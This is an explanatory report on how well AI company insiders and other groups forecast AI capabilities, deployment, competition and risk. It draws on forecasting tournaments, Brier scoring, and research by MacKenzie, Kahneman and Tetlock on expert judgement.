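# How well AI developers and insiders can judge system-wide trends in deployment, competition and risk

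## What is being judged, by whom, and how can a judgement be checked?

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments, investors and journalists regularly ask insiders, the people who work at these companies, how widely people use AI, which company leads and how much danger the technology poses. Lawmakers and investors base their decisions partly on the answers.

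Insiders know the models better than anyone else does, but most of what they are asked to judge happens elsewhere. Hospitals decide whether their staff may use chatbots, rival companies keep their next models secret, and banks or the police hold the evidence of fraud committed with AI. These are all parts of system-wide trends, meaning developments across all companies, users and countries, which no single organisation observes in full. Knowing the models may not help insiders judge these trends, just as designing engines may not help someone predict next year's traffic. Scholars disagree about whether closeness to a technology improves or distorts judgement of its wider course, and settling the question will probably require recorded judgements and a way to score them.

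### Capability, deployment, competition and risk

Insiders have their clearest advantage in judging what a model can do. Researchers usually measure ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which they score AI systems. For example, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of experts to forecast the highest accuracy that any AI model will reach by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies, surveys the panel every month.

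Benchmarks are imperfect evidence even of ability. They become less informative as models improve. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test appeared in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts. After that, the leading models' scores were so similar that the test was hardly useful for comparing them. Developers are also sometimes involved in the tests used to judge their models. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance.

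Deployment is the actual use of AI by people and organisations, as distinct from what a model can do in tests. The panel forecast what share of US working hours would involve help from generative AI by 2030, and the median (middle) expert answered 18%. Current use was also uncertain. Murphy and colleagues showed respondents a figure of 2% for current use, from an early version of an economists' study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, a roughly fourfold spread, and they adopted the midpoint, 4.1%, as the baseline for November 2024.

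Competition concerns who is ahead, by how much, and with what money and staff. A direct question would be which company will have the most capable public model on the last day of next year, and how many months its nearest rival will need to match it. Forecasting projects often ask instead about things that leave a public record. One round of the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covered technology companies' valuations and hiring. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus that asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, which it was. Such questions have clear answers, but they are only loosely related to what people mean by "ahead".

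Societal risk is the harm that AI may do to people at large, whether or not they use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which panel members estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least a stated number of people by 2050. Such a question needs a rule for what counts as AI-driven, and careful people could disagree about whether an accident meets it.

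Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when products and workflows absorb it, and when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security. In US manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity lagged adoption by two to four decades. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, so such long gaps may not hold for AI, although signing up is much weaker evidence of adoption than reorganising a factory. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human level on most economically valuable work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

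Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Quoting either date alone as "what experts think about AI" omits the question they were answering and the 69-year gap between the two answers.

### The groups

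Company leaders are the executives who speak for frontier developers. Their forecasts mostly reach the public through interviews and essays, often without the definitions and dates needed to check them. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' public statements as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, earlier than most of the panel expects. Research staff, the scientists and engineers who build and test the models, are also insiders. Close outsiders evaluate models, fund research or study safety, but don't work for a developer. Academic researchers work on AI at universities, and economists study its effects on work and growth.

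Superforecasters are included because they made very accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Few are AI specialists, so they serve as a test of how far general forecasting skill goes without inside knowledge. Their accuracy is a reference point but no longer an upper limit. In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a test described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although the human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024. The last group, the public, shows what people believe without inside knowledge or proven forecasting skill.

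Studies rarely sort people in exactly this way. Murphy and colleagues' panel had 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company, so the panel's "industry" results are only partly about insiders. The policy group included people from both Epoch AI, a close outsider that measures AI progress, and Brookings, a general think tank.

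The results may also be distorted by a selection effect, because people who answer a survey can differ from those who don't. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the sampling frame but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, made up 14% of the frame and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and their headline results hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because reweighting counts each lab employee who answered about twice but can't show what those who didn't answer think.

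### Marking a forecast

The statement that AI will soon transform work can't be checked. A checkable judgement needs a number, a date and a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding the answer. Even professionals make mistakes when writing such questions. Murphy and colleagues had to drop one about AI use in school lessons because so many respondents misread it. Once the answer is known, the question is called resolved, and the forecasts on it can be scored.

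Scored forecasts can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In an early example, Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, grouped 85 forecasts of rain by stated probability (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). When the forecast put the chance at 80% or more, it rained half the time. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. A forecaster who says 30% every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

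The Brier score captures both qualities in one number. For each question, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average the squares over all questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier's original version counted "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his figures are twice as large.)

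Suppose Ana and Ben forecast whether an AI model will pass a professional exam by December. Ana says 10% and Ben says 25%. The model passes, so Ana's score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben's is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. Ben's lower score is better, although both thought the model was unlikely to pass. If the model had failed, Ana would have done better, but by a much smaller margin.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score if the true chance is 10% | Average score if the true chance is 25% |
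|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Ben, 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1125 | 0.1875 |

The averages follow from a formula in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019). If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. The second comes from the forecaster's error and is zero only when q equals p, so people do best on average by stating what they believe.

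Under this formula, one result also proves little. If the true chance was 10%, as Ana said, the model would still pass one time in ten, and she would then look much worse than Ben. An insider who gave a surprising event a 25% chance when others gave it 10% deserves some credit, but a single event cannot show whether the insider knew more or generally expects more from AI.

Telling a better forecaster from a worse one can take hundreds of results. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers events with a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and scores 0.25 each time, where lower is better. A rival who is 10 points off says 40% or 60% and scores 0.16 or 0.36 depending on luck, or 0.26 on average. The rival's average is only 0.01 worse, while luck moves each of the rival's scores up or down by 0.1. The rival still has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions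 and about a 2% chance over 400.

Luck matters even more when there are many contestants. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 forecasters, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate person, and the very best never won. The top forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same scores, while a few of the many weaker ones happened to err in the direction that events took. The effect shrinks if nobody is close to perfect. It also depends on forecasters making independent errors, but real forecasters may make similar errors because they read the same news.

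Questions about AI are also weaker evidence because their outcomes are linked. MacKay's arithmetic treats each question as a separate draw, but if AI improves faster than people expected, forecasts about four different benchmarks all fail together, and the four results provide little more evidence than one. The best protection is to test forecasters repeatedly, over years and across subjects. Superforecasters kept their accuracy over hundreds of questions and two further years, whereas luck alone would have returned them towards the average. No comparably long record exists for insiders at frontier developers as a group.

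### What nobody can score yet

Some of the most important judgements cannot yet be checked against an outcome. A forecast of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century can't be scored until 2100, unless a catastrophe happens first. Even then, a single outcome would be weak evidence of who judged well. If the century passes safely, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.000001 and a forecast of 10% gets 0.01, where lower is better. Forecasts of the arrival of human-level AI can't be scored yet either, since, as Sarma and colleagues note, a one-time event that has not happened yields no resolved forecasts. Good calibration on next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to forecasts of its arrival.

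Of the indirect tests researchers have tried, the most natural is whether people who forecast short-run questions accurately lean one way on long-run ones. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts on 172 questions from 169 specialists and superforecasters, and 38 of the questions have resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the correlations between accuracy on those 38 and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. But MacKay's formula implies that if two forecasters typically differ by 0.1, their average scores over 38 yes-or-no questions must differ by about 0.03 before the difference is convincing. With accuracy measured this noisily, the test could easily miss a modest link. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

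Participants in that tournament also predicted each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% among those who did it worst. For domain experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This pattern is weak evidence about the risk itself. People who understand the other side's arguments may come to worry less, but people also commonly assume that others think as they do. Since most participants gave low estimates, anyone with a typical view would predict others well without understanding them any better.

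A related method, reciprocal scoring, pays people for how well their forecasts match those of another group, so it can be used when there is no outcome to score against. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a trial with 1,284 online respondents and ten forecasting tasks. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate answers than simply asking, and only slightly less accurate ones than ordinary scoring against outcomes. The review cautions that the trial's set-up was closer to a similar method than to reciprocal scoring itself. A more basic problem is that two groups who share a mistaken belief about AI are rewarded for matching each other's mistake.

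Scoring people's judgements against opinion can also confuse the researchers. Murphy and colleagues asked panel members to forecast whether the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. They then reported the answers as the chance of each scenario actually happening, including 23% for "rapid", when the members had forecast only the panel's opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, and a critic who writes as titotal has published a full explanation of the error.

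Changes in forecasts also provide evidence about the forecasters' judgement before the outcome is known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the panel answered one of its first-round questions again, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Forecasters who have already allowed for all they know should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If a group's estimates move the same way round after round, its earlier estimates were probably not far enough in that direction.

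## Does working close to a technology sharpen judgement or distort it?

Researchers studied how closeness to a subject affects judgement long before anyone applied the question to AI developers. Sociologists asked who trusted nuclear missiles and climate models, while psychologists compared experts' forecasts with later events. Their findings conflict, partly because the sociologists measured people's confidence and the psychologists measured their accuracy.

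### Missiles and climate models

The best-known account is *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance. A missile can destroy an enemy missile in its silo only if it lands very close, so American planners needed to know how accurate their missiles were, but nobody had tested them rigorously. According to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's discussion of the research, the people who produced the accuracy figures were often less sure of them than the people who relied on them second-hand. Supporters of a rival weapon, the bomber, had the deepest doubts. They included Barry Goldwater, who made the missiles' accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

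MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, described a general pattern in how uncertain people are about a technology. Several studies suggested that uncertainty is high among its makers, lower among people who depend on it without making it, and high again among people who feel alienated from it or favour an alternative. The certainty trough is the dip in uncertainty in the middle group. Makers are probably less certain than users because they remember the assumptions behind a figure, while users see only the figure. This pattern differs from what one might expect, which is that the people closest to a technology trust it most and ignorant people fear it.

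The reading group objected that the curve's horizontal axis mixes several things. Goldwater's doubts about missiles probably came less from his distance from the engineers than from his support for bombers and his run for the presidency. If so, the far end of the curve mostly reflects politics. The same problem arises with AI, where a sceptic may be unfamiliar with the technology, a rival researcher or someone who dislikes the companies.

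The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen raised a deeper objection in 2005, after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. She read MacKenzie's account as treating makers as the best judges of their product's accuracy, but the modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to separate makers from users, because scientists at several sites contributed to the models and many people did both jobs.

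This objection weakens the idea that makers judge best more than it weakens MacKenzie's observation about confidence, because makers can be less sure than users and still miss faults that some users see. Neither study compared anyone's judgement with outcomes, though, and Lahsen claims only that modellers are sometimes worse judges than some users, so the two cases can't show how often makers are right.

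The speed of feedback may explain part of the difference. A missile engineer can compare a test flight with a prediction within hours, while a climate modeller must wait decades to check a long-range projection. The journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock note in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), an online debate about expert prediction, that weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals studied. They credit the forecasters' habit of making explicit predictions and revising them after clear, timely feedback. AI developers get quick feedback on benchmark scores but slow and partial feedback on how their products change workplaces.

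The sociologist Harry Collins says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015) that in science, as in love, "distance lends enchantment". The further people are from the scientific work, the more decisively perfect or decisively wrong it looks to them. Distance in time has the same effect, so classic experiments look simpler and clearer now than they did to the people who ran them.

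Collins and MacKenzie agree that people close to the work are relatively unsure, but they differ about people far from it. In MacKenzie's certainty trough, people far away again doubt the technology, whereas Collins expects them to be the most certain of all, whether they believe in it or dismiss it. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different kinds of certainty. Someone far from AI research who is sure that chatbots are a fraud has little confidence in the technology but a great deal in their own opinion, so a survey would have to ask about both.

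### The inside view and the outside view

Psychologists have a more specific explanation of how closeness misleads people. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that each member privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

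Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert in curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody used.

The members had taken the inside view, which means predicting from the details of one's own case. They knew how many chapters they planned and how long the first two had taken. But those chapters were easier than the rest, and the team's commitment was probably at its peak when it wrote them. Nobody could list in advance the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic delays that followed. Each was unlikely, but in a long project some such delay was almost bound to happen. A forecaster who takes the outside view starts from what happened in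 similar cases, then adjusts for anything unusual about the present one.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Kahneman's textbook project illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it, since he calls the accuracy of his colleague Fox's forecast a fluke. He defends the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases, on the general grounds that well-chosen cases will show roughly where the answer lies.

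That condition matters a great deal for AI, because someone who compares AI with electricity will expect decades between invention and large economic effects, while someone who compares it with smartphones will expect years. An insider may reply that no earlier technology could help build its own successor, so none is a fair comparison. This could be true, but people who take the inside view tend to see their own case as unique, so the claim needs evidence of its own.

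Insiders can avoid the inside view, which outsiders can easily take too. Fox was on the team and had all the information needed for the outside view, yet his first estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's. He did not connect the other teams' histories to this team's future until Kahneman asked. A developer's staff may likewise know that earlier products spread more slowly than their makers expected, but leave this out of their forecasts.

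### Tetlock's experts

The most thorough early test of expert forecasting grew out of a 1984 committee meeting on American-Soviet relations. Philip Tetlock, the committee's most junior member, noticed that famous experts were contradicting one another with complete confidence. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living and had more than 12 years' experience on average. By 2003 they had made 82,361 probability estimates, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007). Gardner and Tetlock count about 28,000 predictions, probably because a typical question had three possible outcomes and so produced three estimates.

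A question might ask whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain strength at the next election. The experts spread ten points across the three outcomes, according to the online summary *Expert Political judgment*. Tetlock then scored their calibration and their discrimination, meaning how well they gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that did not. He compared their forecasts with those of undergraduates, informed people working outside their own field, and mechanical rules. One rule gave every outcome an equal chance, and another predicted more of the same.

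On average, the experts did only slightly better than a rule that gave every outcome an equal chance, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models outperformed the experts and both rules. Epstein (2019), in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*, reports that 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly so happened, and that more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not. Experts did about as well as informed people from other fields, and those with access to classified information did no better than those without it. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that extra knowledge stops improving forecasts surprisingly early, at about the level of an attentive reader of a good news magazine.

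Thinking style made more difference. Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs", and those who combine many smaller ideas and tolerate doubt "foxes". Foxes were more accurate. LeCompte reports, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, that after a wrong forecast foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs by 19%. After a correct one, foxes moved 60% and hedgehogs 80%, so hedgehogs learned far more from their successes than from their failures. Epstein adds that hedgehogs were especially poor at long-term forecasts within their own speciality.

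Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Fame may make people overconfident, or the media may choose confident people. Tetlock stresses the mismatch between good judgement and what the media want from pundits, and Tschoegl and Armstrong note that a debate between two foxes, Tetlock's term for experts who draw on many ideas rather than one big one, makes dull television. Whatever the cause, the experts the public hears most are a poor sample of those available.

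Forecasters can also become famous for a single correct prediction. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock grants that hedgehogs, forecasters who rely on one big idea, would be over-represented among people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, although they were less accurate on average. An AI executive's early prediction of the present boom is therefore weak evidence of good judgement without the rest of that person's record.

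The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the questions in Tetlock's study were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessing. Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find silly, which are the ones they answer best. Offering three sensible outcomes also helped the guessers, who might have named absurd figures if they had to supply their own. Caplan adds that the undergraduates, the only ordinary people in the comparison, did far worse than the experts and worse than chance. So the study supports the claim that experts were little better than other informed professionals, which is much narrower than the popular claim that experts know no more than anyone else.

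In a Cato Unbound debate, the finance professor John Cochrane replied that economists mostly make conditional forecasts, such as how much less people would work if taxes rose. He thinks a few firm principles work better for these than a mixture of theories, and cites Milton Friedman's 1968 argument that lasting inflation would not lower unemployment. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock answered that Tetlock's earlier work had already considered each of Cochrane's defences. LeCompte describes several attempts to improve the scores of hedgehogs, the forecasters who rely on a few big ideas, including extra credit for bold successes. No plausible adjustment closed the gap. But these attempts rescored ordinary forecasts of what would happen, so they don't settle whether hedgehogs are better at predicting the effects of a given policy.

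Tetlock has also qualified the results. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the original experts were anonymous and had no public contest to win, so the study measured their ordinary performance. In the later intelligence-agency tournament, training, teamwork and better ways of combining forecasts each improved accuracy. The tournament also offers a closer parallel to insiders. Epstein reports that small teams of its best volunteers beat, by a wide margin, experienced intelligence analysts who had access to classified data.

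Intelligence analysts are only a loose parallel for AI insiders. Analysts with secret reports on a foreign government still have to guess what it will do, but some AI insiders have already seen the next model's test results and help decide when the public will see them. Tetlock's findings are therefore a better guide to what insiders know about elections, jobs or the economy than to what they know about next quarter's models.

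### What insiders have, and what may bias them

The clearest advantage of working close to a technology is private information. A developer's staff may test a model for months before its release, and they see which training methods are working and which have stalled. Suppose outsiders estimate a 25% chance that a new model will reach some benchmark score by December, but a research team has already seen an unreleased model reach it. The team can justifiably put the chance at nearly 100%. This advantage shrinks for longer-range forecasts, because today's test results are less useful for predicting the performance of models that nobody has trained yet.

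Another advantage is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that weapons design depends on it so heavily that nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented if one generation of designers failed to train the next. In AI, tacit knowledge might include a sense of whether a disappointing result reflects a bad idea or a badly run experiment. Collins, in the Physics Today interview, says that experts also learn from their community which published work to ignore, something an outsider can't tell from reading the same papers.

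Collins thinks people can gain part of a practitioner's expertise without doing the work, by talking with practitioners over long periods, as Collins did with gravitational-wave physicists for over three decades. If so, close outsiders such as evaluators and safety researchers may judge AI systems nearly as well as the staff who build them, though they would still lack unreleased results unless a company shared them.

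Several features of company life limit these advantages. Staff have narrow jobs, so an engineer who speeds up training may know little about sales or misuse. Companies that guard their secrets may also restrict information between teams, so an employee answering a survey may not know what colleagues know. Private information from inside one company does not cover its rivals or customers.

Incentives push insiders more predictably, towards optimism. Staff who own company shares gain if investors believe that AI will soon be very valuable, and executives raising money have a reason to sound confident. Pressure within the company may matter as much. Lovallo and Kahneman argue that this pressure, together with biases such as neglecting competitors, makes managers' forecasts for large investments too optimistic.

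The economist Robin Hanson, another contributor to the Cato Unbound debate, describes how such pressure works. A project needs a coalition of supporters, so its managers are reluctant to create records that respected colleagues doubted it. Firms may also prefer an overconfident manager, who pushes the team harder when it falls behind. Hanson has tried to sell companies internal betting markets on sales and completion dates. He says they usually accept that the markets are cheap and accurate but don't want them. Hanson was the seller, however, and the firms may have had better reasons for refusing than he reports.

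Selection effects can produce optimism even if every employee is honest and nobody's pay depends on success. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed engineers estimate the chance that AI will transform the economy within ten years, and their answers spread evenly from 10% to 50%, with an average of 30%. If only those above 40% choose to join a frontier developer, the company's staff will average 45%. A survey would then find that the people closest to the technology expect much more from it than other engineers do and agree closely with each other, even though they learned nothing by joining and did not exaggerate.

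In this example the 30% average is the better estimate, because the engineers who joined knew no more than the others. The conclusion changes if people join because they understood the technology sooner. An early recruit who noticed in 2019 that larger models kept improving had good reason both to hold the belief and to take the job. People who joined out of insight and people who joined out of enthusiasm look the same in a survey, and only the later accuracy of their forecasts can distinguish them.

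### What each account implies for AI

| Account | What to expect of AI insiders | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| MacKenzie's certainty trough | Research staff are less sure of their models than managers, investors and corporate customers are | Research staff are as sure as the customers, or surer |
| Lahsen on modellers | Some users and outside testers find faults that the developers missed | Developers find nearly all serious faults first |
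| Collins on distance | The firmest verdicts, for and against AI, come from people with little contact with the research | Firm verdicts are just as common among research staff |
| Inside view | Insiders expect their projects and products to succeed too soon, and past cases would improve their forecasts | Forecasts based on past cases are no more accurate |
| Tetlock's study | Insiders do no better than well-informed outsiders, and the most quoted are the most overconfident | Insiders clearly beat informed outsiders on scored questions |
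| Private information | Insiders are ahead on the near future of model abilities, and their lead shrinks for later dates and wider effects | Insiders have no lead even on the next few months' benchmarks |
| Selection and incentives | Insiders expect faster progress and larger effects, even on subjects where they have no private information | Insiders' errors fall about equally in both directions |

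Several of these expectations can hold at once. An insider might be well informed about next year's models, too optimistic about how quickly companies will adopt them, and unaware of some of the models' faults. But private information and selection are hard to tell apart when AI improves faster than the public expected, because optimists and well-informed people then make the same correct forecasts. Questions on which progress was slower than expected are more useful for separating the two. Insiders with real information should have foreseen some of those disappointments, while people who are merely optimistic should have missed them more often than everyone else.

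## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been, and who did best?

Since 2022, nearly every group that has forecast AI's abilities has underestimated progress. On the earliest scored questions, AI specialists were more accurate than superforecasters. Executives of AI companies may have been more accurate still, but nobody has scored their statements as carefully. It is hard to tell whether the specialists did better because they knew more or because they generally expect more from AI, and the record gives some support to both explanations.

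### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI.

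Four of the AI questions give the clearest comparison between the groups. Three concerned the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

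| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still considered each one unlikely. If we treat the outcomes as yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Lower is better, and both groups did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. The conversion is rough because the benchmark questions allowed a range of scores.

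A domain expert in this tournament was someone answering questions in their own field. The institute grouped people by expertise, not employer, so the experts' lead over the superforecasters can't show whether staff at AI companies did better than academics.

Climate technology progressed more slowly than people expected, so the climate questions help to separate knowledge from optimism. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

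The climate specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on both climate questions because they expected more progress. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Two questions are too few to establish this, though. The climate specialists were also mostly different people from the AI specialists, and the price of hydrogen depends on electricity prices and government policy as well as engineering.

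Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. That is roughly the gap between the median forecaster and one who beats 57% of the field, and it could easily be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. This fits Tetlock's earlier finding that knowledge improves forecasts up to a point and then mostly stops helping.

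Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between the groups. Taking the median of participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster above 84% of participants. The median helps because individual errors partly cancel, but it can't remove shared errors, and on the AI benchmarks most participants were wrong in the same direction.

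Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecasts were slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and no better than the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have been badly wrong on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose sharply, so the trend rule is a more serious test of human judgement there.

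### A larger panel and four early results

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues launched in June 2025, has produced a larger and more recent record. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey the panel's 339 experts for three years. In the first three monthly rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the experts together wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, experts give a middle estimate, a low figure and a high figure. They put a 25% chance on the true value falling below the low figure and a 25% chance on it exceeding the high one.

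From these ranges, the researchers estimate that about half the variation in the forecasts comes from members' doubts about their own answers and about half from disagreement between members. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely statistically significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists.

This result counts against the idea that working in the AI industry gives people a distinctive view of the future. It is much weaker evidence about insiders, because only 20 of the panel's industry members worked at the leading companies. When comparing 20 people with about 320, average forecasts would have to differ by nearly half a standard deviation for the gap to be convincing. The first outcomes also show that agreement between professions doesn't mean any of them is right.

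| Question | Median expert's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
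| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 | Solved in September 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast was the clearest miss. Only 23% of the experts had a middle estimate of 90% or more for 2030, so most guessed too low even though their forecasts were for four years later. The public did worse, with a median forecast of 50%.

The programming result is less certain because the test was so small. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the test had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem was therefore worth nearly seven percentage points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so the commenter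 thought the jump in score exaggerated the underlying improvement. Even so, GPT-5.2 had already reached the level the median expert expected for 2030.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models, measures it on software tasks. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implied a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

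By then the superforecasters no longer trailed the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected models to manage 3.5-hour tasks by the end of 2026 and eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028. The median expert's date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, and the public's was 2037. Superforecasters had apparently adjusted after several years of surprising results, and adjusting quickly may be part of general forecasting skill.

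Four misses in the same direction are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be, because progress on the four questions is linked. The panel also has no resolved questions yet on which AI clearly fell short of members' forecasts. Until it has some, its scores will favour the members who are most optimistic about AI progress.

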